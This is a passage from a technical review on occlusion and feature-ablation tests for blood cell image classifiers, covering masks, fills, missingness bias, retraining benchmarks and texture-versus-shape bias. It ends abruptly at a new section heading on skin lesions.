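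Segmentation studies usually measure the quality of a mask by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels that the predicted mask $P$ and the true mask $T$ have in common, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

Tsutsui and colleagues trained five segmentation networks. On a scale where a perfect mask scores 1, the network with the best average scored 0.976 for the nucleus, 0.959 for the cytoplasm and 0.915 for platelets, but only 0.800 for vacuoles.

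Vacuoles also had the fewest pixels in the dataset, so the network had less to learn from. But size alone could explain much of the gap. If a predicted outline lies one pixel too far out all the way round, the IoU is still $(20/21)^2 \approx 0.91$ for a nucleus 40 pixels across, but only $(2.5/3.5)^2 \approx 0.51$ for a granule 5 pixels across. A granule mask would therefore probably score below 0.8 even if its makers were just as careful.

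A granule that the mask misses stays visible and may keep the score up, as either of the two redundant clusters did in the invented eosinophil. If the mask extends past a granule, it also hides some cytoplasm or the rim of the nucleus, which may cause part of the drop in score. A mask that is too tight leaves a thin red ring around each hidden granule, and these rings may be enough to keep the score up.

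Widening the mask by a pixel or two removes the rings, but one extra pixel on every side nearly doubles the area of a granule 5 pixels wide, and two extra pixels more than triple it. In a crowded eosinophil, the widened spots would merge and cover most of the cytoplasm. It is worth running the test with the original mask and with one and two pixels added, widening the control mask to match. If the occlusion effect jumps only when the mask starts to touch the nucleus, the nucleus is the more likely cause.

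### A control mask with the same shape

A control mask of equal area can still be an unfair comparison if its shape differs. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, hid part of every image in a set of bird photographs, either as randomly scattered pixels or as one random rectangle, and trained a new network on each altered set. With half of each image hidden, the network reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles. With 90% hidden, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neighbouring pixels are usually so similar that those left visible between scattered gaps supply most of the missing information, whereas a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head.

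Scattered gaps have their own drawback because they add more edges. Twenty round granules have about 4.5 times the total outline of a single disc of the same total area. A network that is sensitive to small, sharp edges will respond to them whatever the gaps cover.

The best control for granules is therefore the granule mask itself, shifted or rotated onto cytoplasm that has none. If an eosinophil has too little clear cytoplasm for this, the tester can lay its mask over the cytoplasm of a monocyte, which has no prominent granules. The tester can't simply subtract the change in the monocyte's score from the change in the eosinophil's, since the two cells belong to different classes. But a large change in the monocyte's score would suggest that the pattern of gaps itself disturbs the classifier.

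### Choosing the fill

Every fill removes something and may add something. For granules, the main options compare roughly as follows.

| Fill | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | colour and texture | dark, hard-edged spots that could pass for basophil granules |
| Mean colour of the dataset | colour and texture | flat spots that could pass for vacuoles |
| Blur | fine texture, but not the average colour | a smooth area, as in an image out of focus |
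| Neighbouring cytoplasm | colour and texture of the granules | seams or repeated texture |
| Inpainting (a generative model fills the gap) | whatever the model does not paint back | new granules or other invented detail |
| Generated counterfactual image | features that separate two cell types | changes elsewhere in the cell |

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared several simple fills on everyday photographs. Filling with black, with the dataset's mean colour, with one random colour per image or with a random colour for each pixel disturbed a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in much the same way. Blur disturbed it less, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise what was in completely blurred photographs, so blurring had left some of the information in place.

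Blur is a particularly poor way to hide granules. A blur strong enough to erase the separate dots spreads their red over the surrounding cytoplasm, and a classifier that has learned to associate reddish cytoplasm with eosinophils might still have most of the information it uses. Blur can, however, help to separate the effect of the granules' texture from that of their colour. If the eosinophil score stays high after blurring but drops sharply when pale cytoplasm replaces the granules, the classifier was probably using the colour.

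Covering the granules with cytoplasm copied from between them seems the best default. The result looks like a cell with too few granules, which occurs in patients. If an eosinophil is crowded with granules, the tester may have to take the cytoplasm from another cell on the same slide and adjust its brightness.

Inpainting can restore the feature it is meant to hide. The generative model fills the gap with whatever it predicts should be there, and next to a two-lobed nucleus it may well predict red granules. A tester who uses inpainting should run the granule detector on the filled images and discard those in which granules reappear.

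### A lost feature or an unfamiliar image?

With any of these fills, the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the classifier was trained on. Researchers call this distortion *missingness bias*, and control masks are meant to address it.

Jain and colleagues showed how strong a cue blacked-out regions can be. They divided photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares and blacked out more and more of them. A ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the squares that seemed least relevant were blacked out first. The predictions also drifted towards the same few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the black squares themselves looked like a pattern. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions mostly had little to do with what was still visible.

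Blacking out part of a medical image can itself change a classifier's diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out areas unrelated to the tumour, which was still visible. An occlusion test on that scan would have wrongly attributed the tumour diagnosis to those areas.

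To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after masking. If $q_c$ is the share of untouched images that it assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ is the share of masked images, the bias is

$$B = \sum_c q'_c \ln\frac{q'_c}{q_c}$$

which is 0 when the shares stay the same. Suppose that a classifier assigns 20% of a balanced set of cells to each of the five types. After a tester applies control masks, it assigns 60% to neutrophils and 10% to each of the others. Then $B$ is 0.38, and the drift towards neutrophils would tend to lower the eosinophil score even if the mask had covered nothing of interest. Opposite changes can cancel out in $B$, so the tester should also count how many cells change label.

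Both studies hid much more of the image than a granule mask would, and Sridhar and colleagues report that the bias depends strongly on how much is hidden. In the blood cell test by Maharani and Wijayakusuma, random black patches barely changed the score. The bias may therefore be small for granules, but it is easy to measure, so there is no good reason to assume it is absent.

Subtracting the drop under a control mask removes the bias only if the masked spots disturb the classifier equally in both places. The effects may differ, because black dots in the cytoplasm look rather like granules, while the same dots outside the cell look like dirt on the slide.

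Repeating the test with different kinds of fill helps, because a blur, a flat colour and copied cytoplasm are unlikely to mislead the classifier in the same way. Agreement between black, grey and the mean colour would be much weaker evidence, since all three leave flat spots with hard edges. Jain and colleagues also tested how much the fill colour matters for LIME, which hides random combinations of patches. They ran it on the ResNet-50 with eight colours, and the patches ranked most important with one colour matched those for another hardly better than randomly chosen patches would.

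With a vision transformer, a tester can avoid fills altogether. The network cuts an image into square tiles and compares them with one another, so the tester can delete a tile and leave nothing in its place. Jain and colleagues found that this removed most of the bias. In one experiment, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the predictions for other objects stayed the same. The predictions were more stable when they deleted tiles from a transformer's input than when they blacked out the same areas for a ResNet-50.

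The tiles are far too coarse for granules, though. A 5-pixel granule fills about 8% of a tile 16 pixels wide, and deleting every tile that contains one would remove most of an eosinophil's cytoplasm and probably some of its nucleus. The method is better suited to hiding a whole nucleus. Using a transformer isn't enough by itself, because the brain scan network was also a vision transformer and still failed when given black patches.

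Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little computation and leaves the classifier unchanged. It replaces the raw outputs $z$ for a masked image with $Wz + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are chosen so that predictions on masked images match those on the untouched images. With five cell types, there are only 30 numbers to fit. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables of patient data. In a granule test, however, the tester should fit it only on control masks. If the images used for fitting had their granules hidden, the correction would restore the eosinophil label and cancel the effect the test is meant to measure.

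### Why retraining answers a different question

Training on the altered images is a more drastic way to answer the objection, because it makes them familiar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), compares methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with a mean colour in both the training and test images, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the ranking is better.

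Their most striking result came from ranking pixels at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on untouched images to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still in the images, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on anything like them. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with half the squares blacked out was much less likely to change its prediction when they hid more.

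Retraining a classifier on images with a feature hidden produces a different network, whose score may not show what the original relied on. Suppose that a classifier recognises eosinophils only by their red granules and ignores the nucleus. Hiding the granules ruins its eosinophil score, which correctly shows that it depends on them. A new classifier trained on images with the granules hidden might learn to use the two-lobed nucleus and do nearly as well as the original did with the granules visible. That result would show that the dataset contains a good substitute for granules, but it should not reassure a hospital about to install the original classifier, which still ignores the nucleus.

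*GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than the behaviour of one particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one they set out to explain, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That is reasonable, but a tester learns very little about the original model if accuracy does not fall.

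Song and colleagues use a two-pixel example to prove that even a fall in accuracy after retraining can mislead. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first pixel. If some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second, an accurate importance map marks whichever pixel the model uses. When it marks the second, ROAR removes that pixel, and a retrained network can still read the label from the first. With a map that always marks the first pixel, the retrained network can never recover the label, so this map gets a better ROAR score even though it contains no information about the model.

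The problem also occurs in practice. When Song and colleagues blurred importance maps, the blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network.

An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to support retraining may also illustrate its weakness. They generated data with 16 inputs, all of which shared a source of random noise, but only four carried information about the label. When they removed the other 12 inputs without retraining the linear model, its accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained it, accuracy fell only once they began removing the informative inputs. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly made useless inputs look important.

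But a linear model can use an input that carries no signal to estimate the shared disturbance and subtract it, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up none of the music. The original model may have relied on those 12 inputs, and the retrained model could then have done the same subtraction with the remaining four. If so, one test correctly showed that the original model used the 12 inputs, and the other correctly showed that the data allowed the subtraction without them.

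Retraining can also add cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Only some cell types have granules to mask, so the outlines of the masked areas could reveal the label.

A laboratory can mostly avoid these problems by training its classifier from the start on images with random gaps, placed without regard to cell type, and then using that same classifier on patients' samples. The classifier has then been trained on images with gaps, and the one being tested is the one used on patients' samples. If someone else has already trained the classifier, a tester has to rely on good fills and controls.

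### Editing the cell instead of covering it

Ideally, a tester would replace an eosinophil's granules with a neutrophil's, leave the rest of the cell unchanged, and see whether the predicted class changes. Two projects on blood cells have built tools that partly do this.

In *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024) trained CytoDiffusion, an image generator that also works as a classifier. It adds random noise to a compressed version of a cell image, then predicts that noise once for each possible cell type. The prediction tends to be most accurate when the assumed type is correct, so the model chooses the type with the smallest average error. The generated cells are so realistic that ten haematologists, who each looked at 288 images, correctly told real cells from generated ones only 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

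The same calculation produces a map of what would have to change for the cell to count as another type. Over $N$ runs, the program averages the difference between the true noise and the noise predicted for type $c$:

$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\epsilon_n - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_n}, t_n, c)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $z_{t_n}$ is the noisy compressed image, and $t_n$ sets how much noise the program added in run $n$. The program then subtracts the corresponding average for the winning type and converts the result back into an image.

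When Deltadahl and colleagues mapped the changes that would turn an eosinophil into a neutrophil, the map mainly highlighted the granular cytoplasm. For turning a neutrophil into an eosinophil, it marked places in the cytoplasm where something should appear and left the shape of the nucleus largely unchanged. For a monocyte compared with an immature granulocyte, it indicated that the vacuoles should be filled in.

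These maps agree well with what haematologists look for, even though the network learned only from cell type labels. But they explain only CytoDiffusion's decisions, not those of other classifiers. Deltadahl and colleagues also interpreted the maps by eye, without making the suggested changes and reclassifying the cell. A tester could use a similar generator to edit cells for testing another classifier, but would need to check that only the granules had changed, since a generator that has learned how eosinophils usually look might also reshape the nucleus.

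Tsutsui and colleagues edit predicted attributes instead of pixels. Their *concept model* has two parts: an attribute predictor and a linear classifier that uses the predicted attributes to identify the cell type. A user can overwrite one attribute, such as changing a neutrophil's granules from pink to purple, and see how this affects the predicted type. The image stays the same, so the edit leaves no patch or seam.

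Changing granule colour in the concept model can still create an unfamiliar input. In this dataset, purple granules belong to basophils and are coarse, so the classifier was probably never trained on a cell with fine purple granules. Granule colour and granule type also carry almost the same information, and the linear classifier has a penalty that favours using few attributes, so it may put most of its weight on one of the two. A weak response to a change of colour could therefore mean that the classifier uses granule type instead. The result applies only to the concept model, not to a network that works directly from pixels.

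The concept model can also help a user find real counterfactual examples. Tsutsui and colleagues searched the dataset for a cell like the neutrophil but with purple granules. A real photograph has no editing artefacts, but it shows a different cell, so a classifier might respond to differences other than the granules.

They also tried editing images by adjusting the internal settings of an image generator. One setting changed cell size and nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio together, which can illustrate how monocytes differ from lymphocytes but can't show which of the two features a classifier uses. Other settings changed nucleus shape or cytoplasm texture. They reported no edits to granules and acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate how precise or realistic the edits were.

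### A checklist for granule tests

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies that explain classifiers of tissue images. They found that most judged their heat maps by eye, and that few combined a test of whether the highlighted region affects the output with checks on its clinical meaning and its consistency between hospitals. Their recommendations concern tissue slides, but most carry over to blood cells with some adjustment:

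- Use fills that could plausibly occur in a real specimen. Innani and colleagues suggest blurring, inpainting with neighbouring tissue or slightly changing the colours, and they advise against black and other solid colours. For granules, neighbouring cytoplasm should be the main fill, with blur as a separate test of texture.
- Try several mask sizes. For granules, this means the original outlines and slightly wider ones, each with a control mask of the same shape.
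- Check that hiding the supposedly important regions does more damage than hiding the others. One way is a deletion curve, which tracks the score as the tester hides regions in order of importance. Innani and colleagues also recommend ROAR, but its results are better evidence about the dataset than about the classifier.
- Report at least one gradient method alongside the occlusion test, and describe where they disagree. For granules, some disagreement is likely just because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse.
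- Repeat the test on images from other hospitals, scanners and stains. The granule detector needs checking again each time, because a colour threshold set for one stain may miss granules in another.

It would also help to have a haematologist review a mix of untouched cells and cells with a filled control mask, without being told which are which. If the haematologist can pick out the filled cells, the classifier can probably detect the edit too. If not, that is useful but not conclusive evidence that the fill adds no new cue, since a network may respond to traces of editing that people can't see.

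## Telling reliance on local texture from reliance on shape

Suppose that removing an eosinophil's granules, with a good fill and good controls, makes the eosinophil score collapse. The classifier clearly depends on the granules, but it may depend just as much on the two-lobed nucleus. Both images contained the nucleus, so the test had no chance to reveal what happens without it. These invented log-odds for one eosinophil illustrate the problem:

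| Classifier | Untouched cell | Granules removed | Outlines destroyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses granules only | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Needs granules and outlines | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Uses outlines only | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Accepts either | 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

A tester who removed only the granules would get identical results for the first two classifiers, although the first ignores shape and the second can't do without it. The last two would also look alike. Altering the two features separately and then together tells all four apart, and the tester can summarise the result as an interaction:

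$$I = L_{\text{untouched}} - L_{\text{no granules}} - L_{\text{no outlines}} + L_{\text{neither}}$$

This is 0 when the classifier uses only one of the features, or when each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other. In the table, it is 5 for the classifier that requires both features and −5 for the one for which either is enough. The calculation should use log-odds because plain scores can make two independent contributions look redundant.

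### Four altered versions of one cell

Nuclear texture needs a test of its own, since a classifier that ignores granules may be using the chromatin instead of any outline. A fuller design therefore compares the untouched cell with four altered versions:

- Remove the granules and leave the outlines of cell and nucleus as they were.
- Flatten the nucleus to its own mean colour, which removes the chromatin pattern but keeps the edge.
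- Cut the image into square patches and shuffle them, which keeps the texture inside each patch but breaks up the outlines.
- Show only a silhouette, with one flat colour for the nucleus and another for the cytoplasm, using the same two colours for every cell.

For a granulocyte, the ideal results would be as follows.

| Classifier | Granules removed | Chromatin flattened | Patches shuffled | Silhouette only |
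|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule-reliant | large fall | little change | little change | large fall |
| Chromatin-reliant | little change | large fall | little change | large fall |
| Shape-reliant | little change | little change | large fall | little change |
| Needs granules and shape | large fall | little change | large fall | large fall |

Removing granules from a lymphocyte changes almost nothing, whether the classifier relies on texture or shape, so the tester has to read the results separately for each cell type.

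Flattening a nucleus is hard to control for, because the cell has no second region of that size and position. One possible control is to replace the chromatin with chromatin from another cell of the same type, which is a similar edit but preserves the kind of pattern the classifier may be using. If the swap lowers the score as much as flattening does, the editing itself probably caused the drop, not the loss of the pattern.

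The shuffled patches must be large enough to preserve local texture but small enough to break up shapes. On an image 224 pixels wide, for example, an 8-by-8 grid gives patches 28 pixels wide, which can hold several 5-pixel granules but would break up a nucleus 80 pixels across. However, shuffling does not change the number of nuclear pixels, so it preserves the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio, the best single clue to a lymphocyte. A classifier that uses this ratio could therefore look as if it relied on texture.

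In *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) dealt with the same problem in close-up photographs of skin lesions. They discarded every patch that contained part of the lesion's edge, then built a new image from alternating patches of lesion and normal skin, so that neither the lesion's outline nor its size remained. A blood cell version would alternate patches of nucleus and cytoplasm, but it wouldn't work for many lymphocytes, whose rim of cytoplasm may be too thin to yield a patch without an edge in it.

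The silhouette is the least natural of the four images. If the classifier still gives the right answer, that is good evidence that the outlines are enough for it. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that they are not, because the classifier was probably not trained on cells in two flat colours.

Training a new network on silhouettes avoids this difficulty but, like any retraining, mainly tests what information the images contain. In *Rapid label-free identification of seven bacterial species*, the researchers retrained their classifiers on the outlines of bacteria alone, and then on images that left only cell length and division pattern. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* uses silhouette training to find out why a network ignores shape. If the same kind of network can learn the task from shapes alone, its usual neglect of shape is a shortcut; otherwise, the network's design is at fault.

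### The cue-conflict experiment

The debate about texture and shape began with photographs of everyday objects. Early experiments put the two cues in conflict instead of removing one. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and recorded which object a network named.

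The best-known version is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so unfamiliarity could have explained the result. They therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 more natural-looking hybrids, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each hybrid to one of 16 categories.

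The measure, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two sources. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16 and 22.1% for ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture was therefore not built into the network's design.

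The size of the original preference is much less certain. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, masked the texture outside the object and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 again. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. When they also shrank the object to half its size, the bias reached 87.7%. They did not retrain the network, so the measured bias depended heavily on how much texture the pictures contained.

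The higher figures also need caution. The network's answers matched either the shape or the texture 65.8% of the time for the original pictures but only 57.1% of the time for the half-size objects, so the half-size result is based on fewer answers. Baker and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues had also tested textured silhouettes on blank backgrounds, and still found a preference for texture. Wolff and Wolff suggest that the results differ because silhouettes lack the contours inside an object, which their own pictures kept. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the result also depends on how much of an object's shape the picture shows.

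In Wolff and Wolff's experiments with simple coloured, patterned and geometric figures, a small network preferred whichever features covered the most pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preference reversed. A tester could probably shift a classifier's answer on a hybrid blood cell, such as a neutrophil nucleus surrounded by eosinophil granules, just by painting in 40 granules instead of 10.

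The ratio can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also object to counting only answers from the test's categories. Across a range of convolutional networks, the top answer among all the ImageNet classes matched the shape in an average of 4% of the hybrids and the texture in 21%. When the choice was restricted to the test's categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and pictures, these averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted set.

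Kim and colleagues replaced the hybrids with separate pictures of shapes and textures. On these, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the hybrids. But they took the shapes from objects with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the textures from objects with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries, which may partly explain the near-perfect balance. Their more useful finding is probably that networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

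Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, use unedited photographs to defend the importance of texture. They report that a network's accuracy on a class differed by up to 66% between images with the class's dominant texture and images with other textures. In a set of natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify, they found that over 90% had a texture not typical of the true class.

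This evidence is partly circular, because Hoak and colleagues labeled each photograph's texture by comparing the network's output on it with the network's outputs on pure textures. A photograph that the network misclassifies as a honeycomb will therefore tend to be labeled with a honeycomb-like texture, whatever caused the error. The labels do partly reflect what the pictures show, since people offered four textures picked the one matching the label 61% of the time, against 25% by chance.

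A more basic drawback for blood cells is that a conflict test measures which of two conflicting features the classifier follows, but a laboratory usually needs to know what happens when one of them fades or disappears. A classifier might follow the granules in a hybrid cell and still identify an ordinary eosinophil when its granules are missing.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make a similar distinction between preference and reliance. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges. They weakened shape by shuffling patches, and colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

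The 3-by-3 shuffle mainly disrupts the overall outline, and the 6-by-6 shuffle also breaks up the parts.

| Alteration | People | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% |
| Patches shuffled, 3 by 3 | 97% | 83% |
| Patches shuffled, 6 by 6 | 76% | 28% |
| Colour removed | about 100% | 92% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object, rather than texture. Not all convolutional networks had this weakness. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle.

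The experiment shows that smoothing did limited damage, but the comparison between texture and shape is less secure because the alterations differed in strength. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably have performed worse after the shuffle. When they later compared different kinds of images, a stronger blur gave broadly similar patterns. This lends the comparison some support, but blurring also damages shape.

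Shuffling also adds straight lines where the patches meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the borders of the shuffled patches onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% after full shuffling. The lines alone therefore reduced accuracy substantially, but they did not account for the whole drop. They are an imperfect control because they also interrupt the object's edges slightly. A granule test that uses shuffled cells needs the same comparison.

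Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images. They rescaled accuracy so that 1 is the accuracy on untouched images and 0 is chance:

$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{untouched}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Smoothing the texture caused a moderate drop for BloodMNIST (blood cell images) and PathMNIST (tissue images) but had little effect on eye and skin photographs. Shuffling generally did less harm than it had with images of everyday objects. Removing colour caused a substantial drop in most of the collections. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour.

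Of these experiments, the one on BloodMNIST comes closest to testing reliance on granules. The moderate drop after smoothing is consistent with some reliance on granules, chromatin or both, but the filter covers the whole image, so the result can't distinguish between them. Greyscale conversion has the same limitation because it removes the red of eosinophil granules along with the purple of the nucleus and the tint of the cytoplasm, although the dark spots of a basophil would still be visible.

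Two other results suggest that the networks also used the arrangement of the cell's parts. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on BloodMNIST was more sensitive to shuffling than one trained on blood cells alone, so pretraining can affect what a network relies on even when the blood cell images are the same. Rotating each patch in place did less harm on BloodMNIST than moving the patches around. Rotation breaks the edges but leaves the nucleus roughly where it was, so these networks may rely more on the position and size of large regions than on a precise outline.

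Lucieri and colleagues come closer to the paired design. They made versions of skin images that contained only texture, shape or colour, or only two of the three. ResNet-50s trained on the original images did poorly on these versions. Lucieri and colleagues infer that the networks had learned entangled features, combinations that stop working when one part is missing. In the terms used here, the networks behaved like classifiers that need several features at once.

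Unfamiliar images would produce much the same result, since a scrambled or sketch-like lesion looks nothing like a photograph. Lucieri and colleagues then refitted only the last layer of each network to the altered images. With the larger collection, a network trained to tell melanomas from moles could use texture, shape or colour alone reasonably well, but with a smaller collection only colour recovered. The network had therefore kept some information about single features that its original last layer didn't use on these images. Refitting is a useful extra step after a failed silhouette test, but it can't show whether the original failure came from entanglement or unfamiliarity.

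### A deep network beside a model built on measurements

Instead of altering the image, one can measure granularity, chromatin and shape directly and train a second classifier on those measurements alone. Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, using 23,227 images of six types of white blood cell. The deep network, YOLO11, worked from pixels. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learned to reproduce the network's predictions from measurements of the nucleus and cytoplasm.

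The shape measurements include the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio, the number of lobes and the circularity of cell and nucleus:

$$\text{circularity} = \frac{4\pi \times \text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2}$$

A circle scores 1 and an irregular outline scores less. Cheong and colleagues measured texture as the standard deviation of each colour channel, within the nucleus for chromatin and within the cytoplasm for granules. This measure is crude because it ignores where the colours are. A cytoplasm dotted with red granules can have the same standard deviation as one that is red on one side and pale on the other.

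The forest gave the same answer as the network for 98.91% of cells. Cheong and colleagues used SHAP to divide the forest's score among the measurements, and reported the remaining gap between the two models' scores as "other reasons". When both models were right, the gap averaged only 0.04. In eosinophils, a strong red signal in the cytoplasm raised the forest's score, as a haematologist would expect.

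The agreement is weak evidence that the two models use the same features. The network was right about 99.84% of cells. A separate forest, trained only on the experts' labels, found an average of 98.9% of the cells in each class. Two models that accurate have to agree on roughly 98.7% of cells, even if one uses only colour and the other only shape. The observed agreement is hardly higher. A small gap between the scores is weak evidence for the same reason, since both models are usually confident and right.

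The cells may also have been easier to classify than usual. Cheong and colleagues tried to remove badly outlined cells before training the forest by keeping only those whose area was within one standard deviation of the mean for their type. Excluding unusually large and small cells probably makes size look like a better clue to cell type than it would be in routine work.

Cheong and colleagues removed the measurements that haematologists had ranked as most important for each cell type, one after another, and retrained the forest on the experts' labels after each removal. Recall for basophils fell from 0.97 to 0.45 after four removals. For lymphocytes it was still 0.98 after five, presumably because a small, round cell with a large round nucleus is distinctive in several ways. This is good evidence that lymphocytes have more redundant features than basophils. But the experiment did not test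 the deep network, so we still don't know which features it relies on.

Nine haematologists and laboratory technologists agreed with 96.9% of the explanations for 18 cells. They judged whether the features matched their own reasoning, so the survey has the same limitation as the expert ratings of explanations written by vision-language models. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement between the models doesn't rule out shortcuts.

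The two models would be more informative if combined with the paired design. A tester could flatten the nucleus, measure the altered cell again and see how far each model's score falls. If the forest's score drops and the network's doesn't, the forest's explanation is wrong for that cell, however well the two models agreed beforehand. If both scores drop by similar amounts for chromatin, granules and outline, the case for using the forest to explain the network is much stronger.

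### Whether texture bias is a fault in cytology

Texture can be better evidence than shape when classifying blood cells. In everyday photographs, a preference for texture looks like a mistake because a cat with an elephant's skin is still a cat. But a blood cell with a two-lobed nucleus and coarse purple granules is more likely to be a basophil than an eosinophil, even though two-lobed nuclei are typical of eosinophils.

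Experts also don't seem to find texture much harder to judge than shape. For the 1,000 cells that Tsutsui and colleagues had labelled twice, the labels agreed on chromatin density 96.5% of the time and on nucleus shape 90.3%. Corrected for chance, the agreement was nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For granule type it was above 0.99. The annotators knew the cell type, which probably raised all these figures.

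Studies of other cells support using both texture and shape. *Estimation of three-dimensional chromatin morphology for nuclear classification and characterisation* reports better results from nuclear texture than earlier work obtained from shape on the same dataset, but the comparison is loose because the studies outlined and tested the cells differently. *Shape-Aware Fine-Grained Classification of Erythroid Cells* (2022) describes a network for red cell precursors that received a silhouette alongside the colour image and consistently did better than a network given the colour image alone. The colour image already contains the outline, so the simpler network apparently did not make full use of it, though the network with the silhouette was also larger because of its extra branch.

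Lucieri and colleagues argue that pushing medical classifiers towards shape can be a mistake. One experiment used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phases, which record how the waves line up, carry most of the information about edges and outlines. When they trained networks on images with the original phases but randomised wave strengths, accuracy fell by 6% and 12% on two sets of everyday photographs and by 9% to 34% on four sets of skin images. Outlines alone therefore seem less adequate for classifying skin lesions than for classifying everyday photographs, although the ranges overlap and the phases carry some texture too.

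The best argument for relying on shape is that it may be more reliable than texture when image quality changes. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the network trained on repainted photographs was more accurate than the ordinary one under every distortion they tried, such as noise and low contrast, except blur. A different stain changes the colour of granules and chromatin more than the number of lobes, so a blood cell classifier that made better use of outlines might also be less affected by changes in staining.

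A classifier that used only outlines would have trouble with many healthy cells. Some neutrophils have two lobes, like most eosinophils, and the granules of a basophil often hide the edge of its nucleus. Identifying these cells requires texture and colour. A large effect from occluding granules is more worrying when the nucleus alone would have been enough to identify the cell, because the classifier is not using the nucleus, which could help when granules stain badly.

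## Hiding everything a clinician would use

An occlusion test usually hides one feature and checks whether the score falls. The reverse test hides the whole region that a doctor would examine, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. A classifier that still succeeds is worrying because it is probably using something outside that region. The tester needs to know where the medical evidence is but doesn't need to guess the shortcut in advance. However, the test doesn't identify which cue the classifier used.

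A tester can give masked images to a classifier trained on whole images, or train a new classifier on masked images. Retraining usually gives more striking scores, but, as with the ROAR benchmark, those scores are better evidence about the images than about the original classifier.

### Skin lesions under black boxes

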